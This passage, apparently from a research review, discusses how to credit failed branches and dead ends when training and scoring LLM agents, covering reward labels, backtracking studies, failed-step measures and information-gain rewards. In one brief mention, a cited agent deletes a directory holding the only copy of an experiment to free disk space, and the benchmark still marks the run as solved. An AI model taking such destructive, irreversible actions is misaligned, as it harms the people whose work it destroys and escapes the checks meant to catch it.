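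*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the labels +1, 0 and −1, and one of its labelled runs includes a typical 0. An agent needed to identify a place from an audio recording. Its first speech-recognition tool returned unintelligible text, and that attempt got 0. A different tool later produced the name. The failed attempt showed the agent that the first tool didn't work on that recording, but gave it no information about which place it was.

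A sound test with a negative answer does bear on the question. Qiu and colleagues' definitions have no obvious place for it, because it isn't an error of any kind, and whether it "directly" advances the solution is debatable. Their appendix suggests how they might decide. They treat a step's ideal reward as a combination of progress towards the goal, G, and information gained about the hidden environment, I:

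R = 0.5 × G + 0.5 × I.

Measuring information gain exactly isn't practical, so the indicator I is 1 if the gain exceeds a small threshold and 0 otherwise. A step that makes progress and gives information gets a mark of 1, one that gives information without progress gets 0.5, and one that does neither gets 0.

By this formula, the check of the server logs gets 1 if eliminating a cause counts as progress. If it doesn't, the check gets 0.5, the same as guessing the wrong column name. The log check rules out the most likely explanation, while the guess only shows that a column doesn't exist, but the threshold discards this difference. The formula also gives 0.5 to a step that makes progress without adding information, such as writing up a conclusion the agent has already reached, even though the labels describe a half-mark step as one with an error in it.

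The word "irrecoverable" causes a separate difficulty because it describes the future. DataPRM is given the history and the step it is marking, including the step's immediate result, but nothing afterwards. It has to predict whether the agent will recover, which depends partly on the agent. A careful agent might reread the dates and a careless one might not, so the same misreading could deserve 0.5 if the first made it and 0 if the second did. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with labels based on continuations, which partly measured the model that wrote them.

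Some actions are irrecoverable. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared a large directory, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. An agent that only reads data can always read it again, so if "irrecoverable" is taken literally, almost every mistake in the sign-up investigation could receive a half mark. It would be easier to label whether the agent had the evidence to avoid the mistake, because graders could check the record up to that step.

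### The sign-up case under both schemes

The two sets of definitions would probably mark the investigation like this:

| Step | Fan and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans to test the tracking fault | +1 | 1 |
| 2. Guesses a column name, gets an error | 0 or −1 | 0.5 |
| 3. Rules the tracking fault out | +1 | 1, if elimination counts as progress |
| 4. Drops it, gives the reason, turns to price | +1 | 1 |
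| 5. Misreads the date and blames the price rise | −1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| 6. Estimates the sign-ups lost to the price rise | −1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| 7. Finds the misreading and drops price | +1 | 1 |
| 8. Reports the phone form as likeliest | +1 | 1 |

It is unclear how Fan and colleagues would score step 2. They introduced the neutral mark partly because agents must learn unfamiliar systems by trial and error, which supports 0. But they also report that many first errors in two of their benchmarks came from badly formed tool calls, so annotators evidently gave −1 to some slips of this kind. Qiu and colleagues' half mark fits the step exactly, since their own example is an agent that asks for a column that isn't in the file.

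Step 5 is a clear −1 under Fan and colleagues' definitions, because the agent misinterprets what a tool returned. A judge model might miss the error, given how readily judge models award +1. DataPRM is more likely to detect it because it can query the price records itself, but it's unclear which mark it should give. The misreading produces no error message, so it doesn't trigger the feedback that a half mark requires, which suggests 0. However, 0 is for errors that make recovery impossible, and the agent recovers two steps later.

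Five of the eight steps (62.5%) earn +1 whichever mark step 2 gets. Under Qiu and colleagues' marks, the average is 0.69 if steps 5 and 6 get 0, and 0.81 if they get half marks. An agent that read the date correctly the first time would finish in six steps, with 83% of them earning +1 and an average of 0.92. Both schemes correctly rank that agent first.

They also rank the agent that stops after step 4 and names the price rise above the one that continues. The early report has four +1 steps out of five (80%) and an average of 0.90. Qiu and colleagues' outcome term can correct this only if the judge tells the two reports apart. If steps 5 and 6 get 0 and the judge accepts both reports, the agent that stopped early gets a total reward of 0.95 and the one that found the phone form gets 0.84. If the judge rejects the early report, its last step also drops to 0, and its total falls to 0.35.

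## Whether failed branches help or harm the model that makes them

A language model's earlier text affects what it writes next, so an abandoned branch can still influence the model after it has moved on. Grading each step separately misses this effect. A developer has a reason to encourage failed branches if they teach a model to search, and to discourage them if they mislead it later in the same attempt, regardless of how useful each branch was as a test. The experiments seem to conflict. Models trained on searches full of mistakes have beaten models trained on clean solutions, but reasoning models answer better when researchers delete their failed branches.

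### Training on messy searches

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

"Stream of Search" compares two models of the same size trained on the same 500,000 puzzles. One learned from records of simple search programs attempting the puzzles, including their wrong turns and returns to earlier points. The other learned from a clean solution to every puzzle. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target, so the first model saw 285,000 correct solutions and the second saw 500,000. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches still solved 51.27%, while the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%.

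The comparison favours the search model because it can try many routes within one answer. Gandhi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right route appeared anywhere in it, and the other model had learned to write one solution and stop. Part of the gap therefore comes from having more than one try.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a task closer to an investigation, in which the model must find a path through a hidden network. The model is shown only the moves available from its current position, so a legal move may prove to be a dead end several moves later. Training on clean paths plus failed branches, each labelled with the point to return to, raised the share of networks solved by 72.7 percentage points over training on clean paths alone. The gain was 17 to 18 points on small Sudoku puzzles and 13 points on a block-stacking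 task.

The gain on the networks was probably so large because even the most skilled solver can't avoid every dead end there. It can't tell that a branch fails until it follows it. The agent investigating the sign-ups likewise can't know that the tracking software is sound until it opens the server logs. A model trained only on paths without dead ends has no examples of going back.

Correct solutions still help a model that has learned to search. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, took failed Countdown searches, inserted the next correct step after some of the failed tries, and let the model continue from there. They then trained the model on the resulting searches. After reinforcement learning, it solved 75% of puzzles with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. A search model given reinforcement learning without this training solved 65% and 66%.

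Moon and colleagues varied how many failed attempts they kept before the inserted step. Keeping as many as possible made the text more natural for the model, but fewer searches succeeded, possibly because the failures used up the space the model had for searching. Keeping a random number worked best, by about 2 points. They also gave the model a bonus the first time it explored each correct intermediate step, which added less than 1 point.

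### The same compute spent on fresh attempts

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained a backtracking model on complete search records and a direct model on only the correct paths from those records. They gave both models the same amount of computation to remove the advantage of extra tries. On each test puzzle, the backtracking model wrote one long search, while the direct model made many independent attempts and succeeded if any was right.

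Compute grows faster than length because a model compares each new token (a piece of text) with all the earlier ones. A text of T tokens needs about T(T + 1)/2 comparisons, which is 8.4 million for one search of 4,096 tokens and 1.05 million in total for eight attempts of 512 tokens each. At equal compute, the direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

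Qin and colleagues give three explanations:

- **Copied habits.** On Countdown, the backtracking model made many mistakes on the same puzzles where the search program had made many. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Larger backtracking models did no better on Countdown, because the program they imitated solved only 57% of the puzzles.
- **Wordiness.** A version trained to skip one written step of the search performed about as well as the direct model. It solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, and the original backtracking model solved 102.
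- **Depth.** A Countdown solution takes only three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, so starting again throws away much more work. When Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown puzzles together, the direct model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more Sudoku cells, the backtracking model's lead shrank, although the result was unclear for the smaller of two model sizes.

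Reinforcement learning then changed the results on Countdown. Rewarded only for correct answers, the backtracking model learned searches that differed from those it had copied, and its accuracy rose to nearly 70%, above the program's 57%. The direct model got better at solving puzzles on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped less. The reward gave no credit for dead ends, which adds to the case for ignoring them when someone can check the answer.

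The direct model's lead on Countdown depends on having a way to check which attempt is correct. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common solution instead, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt, partly because Countdown puzzles often have several correct solutions, which split the vote. The shop has no such check, so if the agent investigated the sign-ups eight times from scratch, the shop would have no reliable way to choose among the eight reports. It might do better to pay for one investigation in which the agent keeps track of what it has ruled out.

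### Counting abandoned steps

The models in these puzzle experiments were small. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten large reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-oss-120B, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 16 times. Claude then converted each reasoning trace into a graph of its steps and marked the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of marked steps divided by the total number of steps.

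"Failed" here means abandoned. A step in a failed branch can be valid, and every step of a trace can count as successful even if the final answer is wrong.

Hard questions produce more abandoned branches and more wrong answers, so Feng and colleagues compared each trace with the average for its question. For all ten models and in both subjects, traces with more abandoned steps than usual for their question were also wrong more often than usual. Longer traces and traces with more rereading and checking also tended to be wrong more often, but less consistently. In mathematics, Claude did better when it checked more. The timing of the first failed step made little or no difference.

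Feng and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and picked the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction for each problem. This improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over picking at random. The method is tempting for open-ended work because it needs no answer key or judgement of correctness.

They treat this selection test as evidence that abandoned branches cause errors, but the test can't show that. Selecting attempts by a symptom of error works as well as selecting them by a cause. An attempt that happens to start on a good route will have few abandoned branches and will usually be right, even if abandoned branches do no harm.

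A correlation between backtracking and low accuracy need not mean that backtracking hurts. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo their moves in spatial puzzles. Less accurate models backtracked more, but the models that backtracked heavily were also the ones that gained accuracy from being allowed to, because they occasionally found solutions they would otherwise have missed. The stronger models rarely undid a move, and their accuracy stagnated or fell.

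The correlation can have the opposite sign. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal numerical states instead of written words. It counts a backtrack when a model favours one answer for at least three consecutive steps, then favours another for at least three and ends on it. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions where this happened. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the models were often dropping an answer that only looked right. This suggests that the revisions were useful, but the evidence is again correlational.

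### Deleting a failed branch

An editing experiment by Feng and colleagues gives better evidence of harm. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B and cut each one off after a failed branch. The model then continued each trace eight times with the branch left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

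| Model and branch edited | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Short summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Since the model had already abandoned the branch, or was about to, Feng and colleagues conclude that current models do not fully "unsee" past mistakes. The summary preserved 81% to 92% of the gain in three of the four rows, but only 17% for GPT-oss-120B's first failed branch.

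The figures probably overstate the harm of an average dead end, because Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. A branch that helped the model, by showing it what to avoid or by producing a result it used later, would mostly turn up in traces that ended correctly. The experiment shows that failed branches hold back some attempts that go wrong, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted every failed branch.

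Beresnev and colleagues note that deleting a failed branch can also lead a model to repeat the mistake, so their system leaves a short note giving the reason for the failure and a summary of what the model tried. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes the same dilemma for small models that call software tools. When a failed call stayed in the text, the models repeated it token for token on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. But if an agent always takes its likeliest next action, deleting a call it made itself restores the exact situation that produced the call, so the agent will make it again. The paper concludes that the text has to change after a failure, and that the change should be something other than the failed call.

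In the sign-up case, it is best to replace the wrong column name at step 2 with the list of real column names.

A complete record of a failure may be more useful when the failure produced evidence. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a second try at 181 failed software repairs. A plain retry fixed 54. The agent fixed 71 when its instructions included the record of the failed attempt, and 67 when they included a lesson the model had written from that record. Gains across the four kinds of memory tested ranged from 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. When the agent had seen earlier test results, its retries also broke other parts of the program more often, which reduces the apparent gains.

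These results don't establish that memory helps, but they show no sign of the harm that Feng and colleagues found. This may be because a failed repair comes with test results, which contain information about the program that the next attempt can use, while a failed derivation in mathematics leaves mostly the model's own reasoning, and the correct proof may not need any of it. Ye and colleagues' agents also started over from the original files, while Feng and colleagues' models continued in the middle of their reasoning.

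The sign-up investigation has dead ends of both kinds. Step 3 found the same fall in the server logs, which the agent needs to know for the rest of the inquiry. Without steps 1 to 4, the tracking fault would again look like the most likely cause, with a probability of 0.4, and the agent would have to repeat the check or report a cause it had already ruled out. Deleting steps 5 and 6 would lose nothing, because they added only a misread date and an estimate based on it.

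### Leaving a branch too early

Counting abandoned steps treats all abandoned branches alike, whether they were hopeless or one step from the answer. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases with a system that converts a trace into a tree of intermediate results and determines, at each point, whether a correct solution is still reachable. They treat leaving a branch that can no longer succeed as a justified switch, and leaving one that still can as a failure they call branch abandonment.

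The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game similar to Countdown, and planning problems. A common shortcut for detecting premature switches is to look for words such as "alternatively", which often signal that a model is changing course. In half of the steps this shortcut flagged, the model was leaving a branch that was already dead. A training penalty on such words would therefore suppress justified backtracking as often as premature switching.

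A process reward model did no better on one of the logic puzzles. The solver made an assumption to explore one case, derived a result that contradicted it, and later correctly retracted the case. The reward model missed the contradiction and flagged the retraction.

ARBOR also measures the effects of each kind of failure. The table shows three kinds. The middle column gives the typical share of a trace's tokens that the model uses because of the failure. The last column gives the odds of a wrong answer in traces with the failure, divided by the odds in traces of the same length on the same task without it. A value of 1 means no difference.

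| Failure | Tokens spent as a result | Odds of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Rejecting such a branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Deriving a result that doesn't follow | 2.6% | 2.90 |

Switching away from a good branch wasted a lot of the model's effort but hardly changed the chance of a wrong answer, because the model usually came back or found another route. False steps did make wrong answers more likely. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of them, and most wrong answers rested on at least one. The correlation Feng and colleagues found between abandoned branches and wrong answers may therefore come partly from errors made inside those branches, rather than from abandoning them.

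The labels for premature switching are less reliable than the labels for false steps. When four experts reviewed samples, they confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions ARBOR had flagged, but only 32% of the premature departures from an unfinished line of reasoning. The keyword shortcut's rate was 27%. Even in a puzzle with one solution, people often can't tell from the text whether a branch could still have led to it.

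Li and colleagues exclude open-ended reasoning from their claims because their method needs verifiable answers and a finite set of possibilities. That restriction affects their figures for harm as well as their labels. A solver that wrongly rejects the right branch of a logic puzzle will eventually find that nothing else fits. If the shop's agent misread the logs and wrongly ruled out a real tracking fault, the remaining causes would still look plausible, and nothing would force it to go back. The mistake would waste time and also prevent a correct report.

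### Dead ends in the search for an explanation

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shop's problem. It tests eight language models on 27 datasets about finding the best explanation for a set of observations, in areas such as medical diagnosis, software faults and cyberattacks. The results at first agree with Feng and colleagues'. Within a dataset, longer traces tended to be less accurate. Traces that led to wrong answers had more backtracking, more expressed uncertainty and more branching around the middle.

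Correct traces compared candidate explanations more thoroughly than wrong ones, scoring 0.62 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used more of the evidence (0.72 against 0.61), but the explanations they proposed were less varied (0.59 against 0.70). Proposing many causes seems to do little good unless the model goes on to test them against the evidence. A language model assigned these scores, and Salimi and colleagues didn't systematically check its accuracy.

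One of their tests shows the opposite fault, seldom abandoning a hypothesis. The model had to name the group behind a cyberattack and could change its answer after each of four to six instalments of evidence. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, it named the same group every time. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and 2 went from right to wrong.

Most of these unchanging answers were wrong. The models ended on the right group in about 79 episodes, and 7 of those had begun with a wrong answer, so at most 72 of the 314 unchanging episodes were right. In at least 242 episodes, about 60% of the total, the model therefore kept the same wrong group as the evidence came in. Changing answers more often was not enough by itself, since the weakest model changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never got one right.

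These stubborn episodes would have a low failed-step fraction, because a model that never drops a hypothesis has no abandoned branches. The shop's agent would also have a low fraction if it blamed the tracking software at step 1 and interpreted everything afterwards on that assumption.

In tests where models could choose their questions, Salimi and colleagues had a judge model mark each question as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. The share of relevant questions fell as the episodes went on, from 52% to 25% for the best model. The decline may reflect aimless questioning, or it may occur because harder cases last longer. The measure could also undervalue dead ends, since a judge given disease A as the correct answer may mark a medical test as irrelevant even though it ruled out disease B.

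### Credit for the attempt, and the cost of carrying it

None of these experiments rewarded a model for a sound idea that failed. They changed the examples a model learned from or the text it saw while working. Moon and colleagues gave a bonus only for steps on a correct route. The studies can therefore show whether a failed branch helps or hinders what comes next, but they can't measure the value of the branch itself. All the tasks had known answers, so researchers could count a branch as harmful when it made the model less likely to reach them.

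A branch can be worth trying even if keeping it in the agent's context is harmful. After step 3, the agent needs only the result of the log check, not the queries. A developer can give step 3 full credit in training and, while the agent is working, replace steps 1 to 4 with one line saying that the server logs show the same fall and the tracking fault is ruled out. How much credit step 3 gets depends on how much information the refutation provides.

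The same distinction applies to training examples. Gandhi and colleagues' results favour showing a model failed searches, but Qin and colleagues' results show that the model will copy inefficient searches as well as learn to recover. A developer who rewards every sound dead end would probably get more of them, and each one takes up space and may distract the model later. The extra dead ends are worthwhile when the agent has no easier way to find the answer, as in Beresnev and colleagues' hidden networks, but they are harder to justify for a puzzle that a model could solve in three operations.

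Using the failed-step fraction as a score would remove the harm done by dead ends, but also much of the inquiry. The table applies this score to four versions of the sign-up investigation, assuming that the model drawing the graph marks every step spent on an eliminated cause as abandoned. The last column gives the probability that the cause named in each report is correct, given the evidence its agent had gathered.

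| Investigation | Abandoned steps | Failed-step fraction | Probability of the cause it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the tracking fault at once, with no test | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Stops after step 4 and names the price rise | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Reads the date correctly and names the phone form | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Misreads the date, corrects it and names the phone form | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

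The score correctly ranks the agent that read the date properly above the one that misread it, but its order is otherwise backwards, with the untested guess first. This problem rarely arises in competition mathematics, because the models reason at length on every attempt. An investigation by elimination consists largely of failed routes, so its failed-step fraction rises as the work becomes more thorough.

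ARBOR's distinction between justified and premature switches suits the shop example better. Nobody can compute exactly which causes are still possible, but the evidence allows a rough judgement. Dropping the tracking fault at step 4 is justified because its probability has fallen to zero, and so is dropping the price rise at step 7. Dropping the tracking fault straight after the failed query at step 2 would be premature, but a count of abandoned steps would favour an agent that did so over one that waited until step 4.

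## Credit for what a failed test reveals

Under the information standard, checking the server logs earns credit for ruling out the most likely cause, though it would be scored as wasted if we only counted abandoned steps. There are several formulas for calculating this credit, and their results differ most for tests that refute a favourite hypothesis.

### Three measures, in bits

The usual unit of information is the bit. Learning that an event with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss is worth 1 bit and an event with a one in eight chance is worth 3. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits an investigator would gain by learning the answer:

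H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible causes. Entropy is zero when one cause is certain and highest when all are equally likely. At the start of the sign-up investigation, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 1.85 bits.

The simplest measure of a step is the fall in uncertainty, meaning the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Entropy falls to 1.46 bits once the server logs rule out the tracking fault, so step 3 scores 0.39 bits.

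The shift in belief, or relative entropy, compares each new probability q with the old one:

D = q₁ log₂(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log₂(q₂/p₂) + …

Ruling out the tracking fault multiplies the probability of every other cause by 1/0.6. The tracking fault adds nothing to the sum because its new probability is zero, so D is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits. In general, ruling out a cause with probability p shifts belief by log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the other causes.

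The expected gain is the average over the results a test might have, so the agent can calculate it before running the test. Checking the logs has a 0.4 chance of confirming the tracking fault, which would remove all 1.85 bits of uncertainty, and a 0.6 chance of ruling it out, which would remove 0.39 bits. The average is 0.97 bits. Averaging the shifts in belief, 1.32 bits for a confirmation and 0.74 for a refutation, also gives 0.97.

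Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the answer in some decision problem, and a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. They show that when both come from the same problem, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected information.

Crediting the choice at step 1 by its expected gain avoids outcome bias. A decisive test of the tracking fault had an expected gain of 0.97 bits, compared with 0.88 for the price rise, 0.72 for the phone form and 0.47 for the seasonal dip. The agent therefore chose the best test by this measure, whatever the result. This ranking ignores the time and effort each test takes, so a very quick test of the phone form might still have been a better place to start.

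### When the favourite fails

The fall in uncertainty and the shift in belief are equal on average but can differ sharply for a particular result. Suppose one cause has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. If a test refutes the most likely cause, the other ten rise to 0.1 each, and entropy rises from 0.80 to 3.32 bits. The table compares this test with the server log check, in bits.

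| Test and result | Chance of the result | Fall in uncertainty | Shift in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs rule out the tracking fault | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Logs confirm the tracking fault | 0.4 | 1.85 | 1.32 |
| Test refutes the 0.9 favourite | 0.1 | −2.52 | 3.32 |
| Test confirms the 0.9 favourite | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A developer who rewarded reductions in uncertainty would penalise the refutation of the favourite hypothesis by 2.52 bits, even though it is the most instructive result in the table. The agent is now less certain, but it has avoided an error it would otherwise have put in its report. Scoring by the shift in belief instead gives this refutation the highest score in the table and the expected confirmation almost nothing.

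*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* defends the penalty, calling a negative gain a "desirable penalty signal" because it discourages an agent from retrieving documents that confuse it or conflict with its reasoning. That makes sense if the documents are misleading, but a sound refutation of a strong belief also conflicts with the agent's reasoning and produces the same change in entropy.

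The fall in uncertainty also depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. The agent could split each of the other three causes into two equally likely versions, for example a form that broke on iPhones and one that broke on Android phones. Ruling out the tracking fault with the same logs would then raise entropy slightly, from 2.45 to 2.46 bits. The shift in belief would still be 0.74 bits.

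Crediting the fall in uncertainty has the advantage that an agent can't inflate its total, because the falls add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Credits for changes in expected success likewise add up to the change over the whole attempt. Shifts in belief also add up to the overall shift when each result rules out a cause. For example, ruling out the tracking fault and then the price rise gives 0.74 + 1.00 = 1.74 bits, the same as ruling out both with one query.

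Cruder measures of changing belief can reward an agent more for learning less in several steps than for learning everything at once. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares two ways of learning about 16 equally likely possibilities. One reveals the right possibility at once, and the other halves the list three times, leaving two possibilities open. Relative entropy gives the complete answer 4 bits and the incomplete one 3. If the score is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the complete answer gets 1.875 and the incomplete one gets 3, because each halving adds 1. Frankel and Kamenica show that valid measures of information are the only reward schemes that never give a reason to delay revealing what one could reveal now.

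### A search for surprising results

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built around how much a result shifts belief in a hypothesis. The system receives a dataset but no question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, and analyse the result. The system asks a model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. Each set of answers gives a probability distribution, and the surprise is the relative entropy between the two distributions. The search favours branches of its hypothesis tree that have produced surprises, while still trying others.

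In 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that counted as surprising than other search strategies with the same reward did. Most of these were hypotheses that the model had predicted would hold but the data did not support. A reward based on surprise can therefore give the search credit for a failed hypothesis.

The rule for counting surprises gives less credit to some dead ends. AutoDiscovery counts a result as a surprise only if the model's average belief crosses 0.5, and the search scores each hypothesis 1 or 0 on that basis. Belief in the tracking fault starts at 0.4, so confirming it would count but ruling it out wouldn't. When an investigator has four or five rival explanations, most start below 0.5, and refuting them earns nothing.

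To compare the system's surprises with human judgment, Agarwal and colleagues had researchers with master's or doctoral training rate 1,620 hypotheses. The raters were surprised by 67% of those found with the belief-shift reward, compared with 11% of those found when the system simply asked a model whether a hypothesis was surprising. However, average ratings for usefulness (0.78 to 0.80) and interest (0.73 to 0.76) were almost the same for every reward tested.

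### Surprising only once

AutoDiscovery measures the model's initial belief in each hypothesis without showing it what the search has already found. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues argue that this counts the same discovery repeatedly. In the shop, an agent that had found the same fall in the server logs could earn credit again by finding it in the confirmation email records, even though the second result would no longer be surprising.

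Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed the original system's hypotheses alongside its earlier results and judged that those results already largely implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. The researchers next showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its first opinion, and counted a surprise if its belief then moved by at least 0.3 in either direction. The average number of surprises in 200 tests fell from 85.1 to 53.3. Some hypotheses became surprising only with the added context, presumably because the earlier results had suggested the wrong outcome.

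The 0.3 rule suits a dead end better than a rule that requires crossing 0.5. Under the 0.3 rule, the tracking fault's drop from 0.4 to zero would count, and so would the price rise's drop from 0.5.

Correcting the reward to use updated beliefs changed which hypotheses the search explored, but the search found nearly the same number of surprises as it did with fixed beliefs. This is probably because the reward only decided which part of the tree to explore next. The system still chose at random among the untested hypotheses there, including ones that earlier results had already answered.

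Agarwal and colleagues then changed how the system chose hypotheses to test. It discarded a hypothesis if earlier results had already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, dropped near-duplicates, and picked the remaining candidate that least resembled past ones, though a novel candidate isn't necessarily worth testing. The new search found 30.6% more surprises than the old one, or about 41 more in 500 tests. The gain over the old search with duplicates removed was 13.4%, or about 21, so removing duplicates accounts for roughly half the improvement.

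The reported gain is also on the measure the new search was designed to increase, and the same model supplied the beliefs for both the filter and the final count. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask experts whether the extra discoveries were worth having. They acknowledge that the filter may suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look when evidence conflicts.

### When a simulator knows the right belief

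In a simulated task, the developer can calculate the right probabilities because the software contains the rules connecting the hidden answer to the evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026), Sin, Feng and colleagues use these probabilities to decide when an agent should stop testing and answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs.

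In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and not found it, so it is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. A teacher program uses these probabilities, but not the cylinder's location, to look ahead and rate each possible action. Lifting either remaining cup scores about 0. Naming cup 4 scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there, so a lucky guess gets no credit. A reward for correct answers would give full credit to half of these guesses.

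The opposite mistake costs much less. An unnecessary extra step usually lowers the score by about 0.2, or 0.5 in the game MineSweeper, so answering too early in the cups task costs about 37 times as much as one extra test. (These scores are natural logarithms, and one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

The same reasoning applies to the sign-up report at step 8. The teacher scores an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, which is −0.41 for a probability of 0.67. Testing the phone form directly would settle the matter and leave only the 0.2 penalty for the delay, so the agent should test before reporting. If the delay penalty were 0.5, it should report straight away. A report made before the test is still useful if it states the remaining doubt, whereas the cups task allows only an answer or another lift.

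Sin and colleagues trained three small models that can read images and tested them on three sets of tasks. HiddenGames contains new versions of the games used in training, Pro-Worlds requires the agent to explore a large picture through a small window, and RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and task set, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training the models only on whether their answers were correct lowered accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the method. The share of answers given before the evidence was sufficient fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

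Before each action, the agents also wrote down which answers they still thought possible. Sin and colleagues tested whether rewarding the accuracy of these statements helped. The table shows one model's accuracy after different kinds of training. The three trained versions used the same amount of data.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
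| Reward for actions only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Reward for actions and stated beliefs | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Reward for stated beliefs only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Rewarding stated beliefs alone didn't teach the model when to stop, and the model did worse on the two unfamiliar sets than it had with no training. That version also lacked a rule that withheld positive credit from actions the teacher rejected, so its results may partly reflect the missing rule. Accuracy varies by up to 4 points between training runs, so only the larger gaps are reliable.

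The untrained models' main problem was acting against what they had written. When the evidence was insufficient and their own statement listed several possible answers, they still answered on 3% to 68% of turns. Rewarding actions reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%. Adding the belief reward made the model in the table rely too much on its own statements. In HiddenGames, when its statement named a single answer but the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the belief reward.

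The method taught the models to keep testing, but not to choose better tests. A step by a trained agent added about as much evidence as a step by an untrained one. The reward hardly distinguishes useful tests from useless ones, because the only penalty for a useless test is the delay. When Sin and colleagues changed the teacher to reject tests that added no evidence, the share of informative steps rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on the games used in training and barely changed on the other two sets.

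### Measuring the agent's own beliefs

Outside a simulator, nobody can look up the right probabilities. Using the agent's own confidence instead lets errors count as discoveries. Suppose misreading the date at step 5 leads the agent to assign 95% probability to the price rise and to split the other 5% between the phone form and the seasonal dip in the same proportions as before. The table shows each measure in bits, calculated once from the probabilities the evidence supports and once from the agent's own.

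| Step | Fall in uncertainty (evidence) | Shift in belief (evidence) | Fall in uncertainty (agent) | Shift in belief (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Rules out the tracking fault | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5. Misreads the date | 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| 7. Finds the misreading and drops price | 0.54 | 1.00 | −0.59 | 4.32 |
| All other steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.93 | 1.74 | 0.93 | 5.77 |

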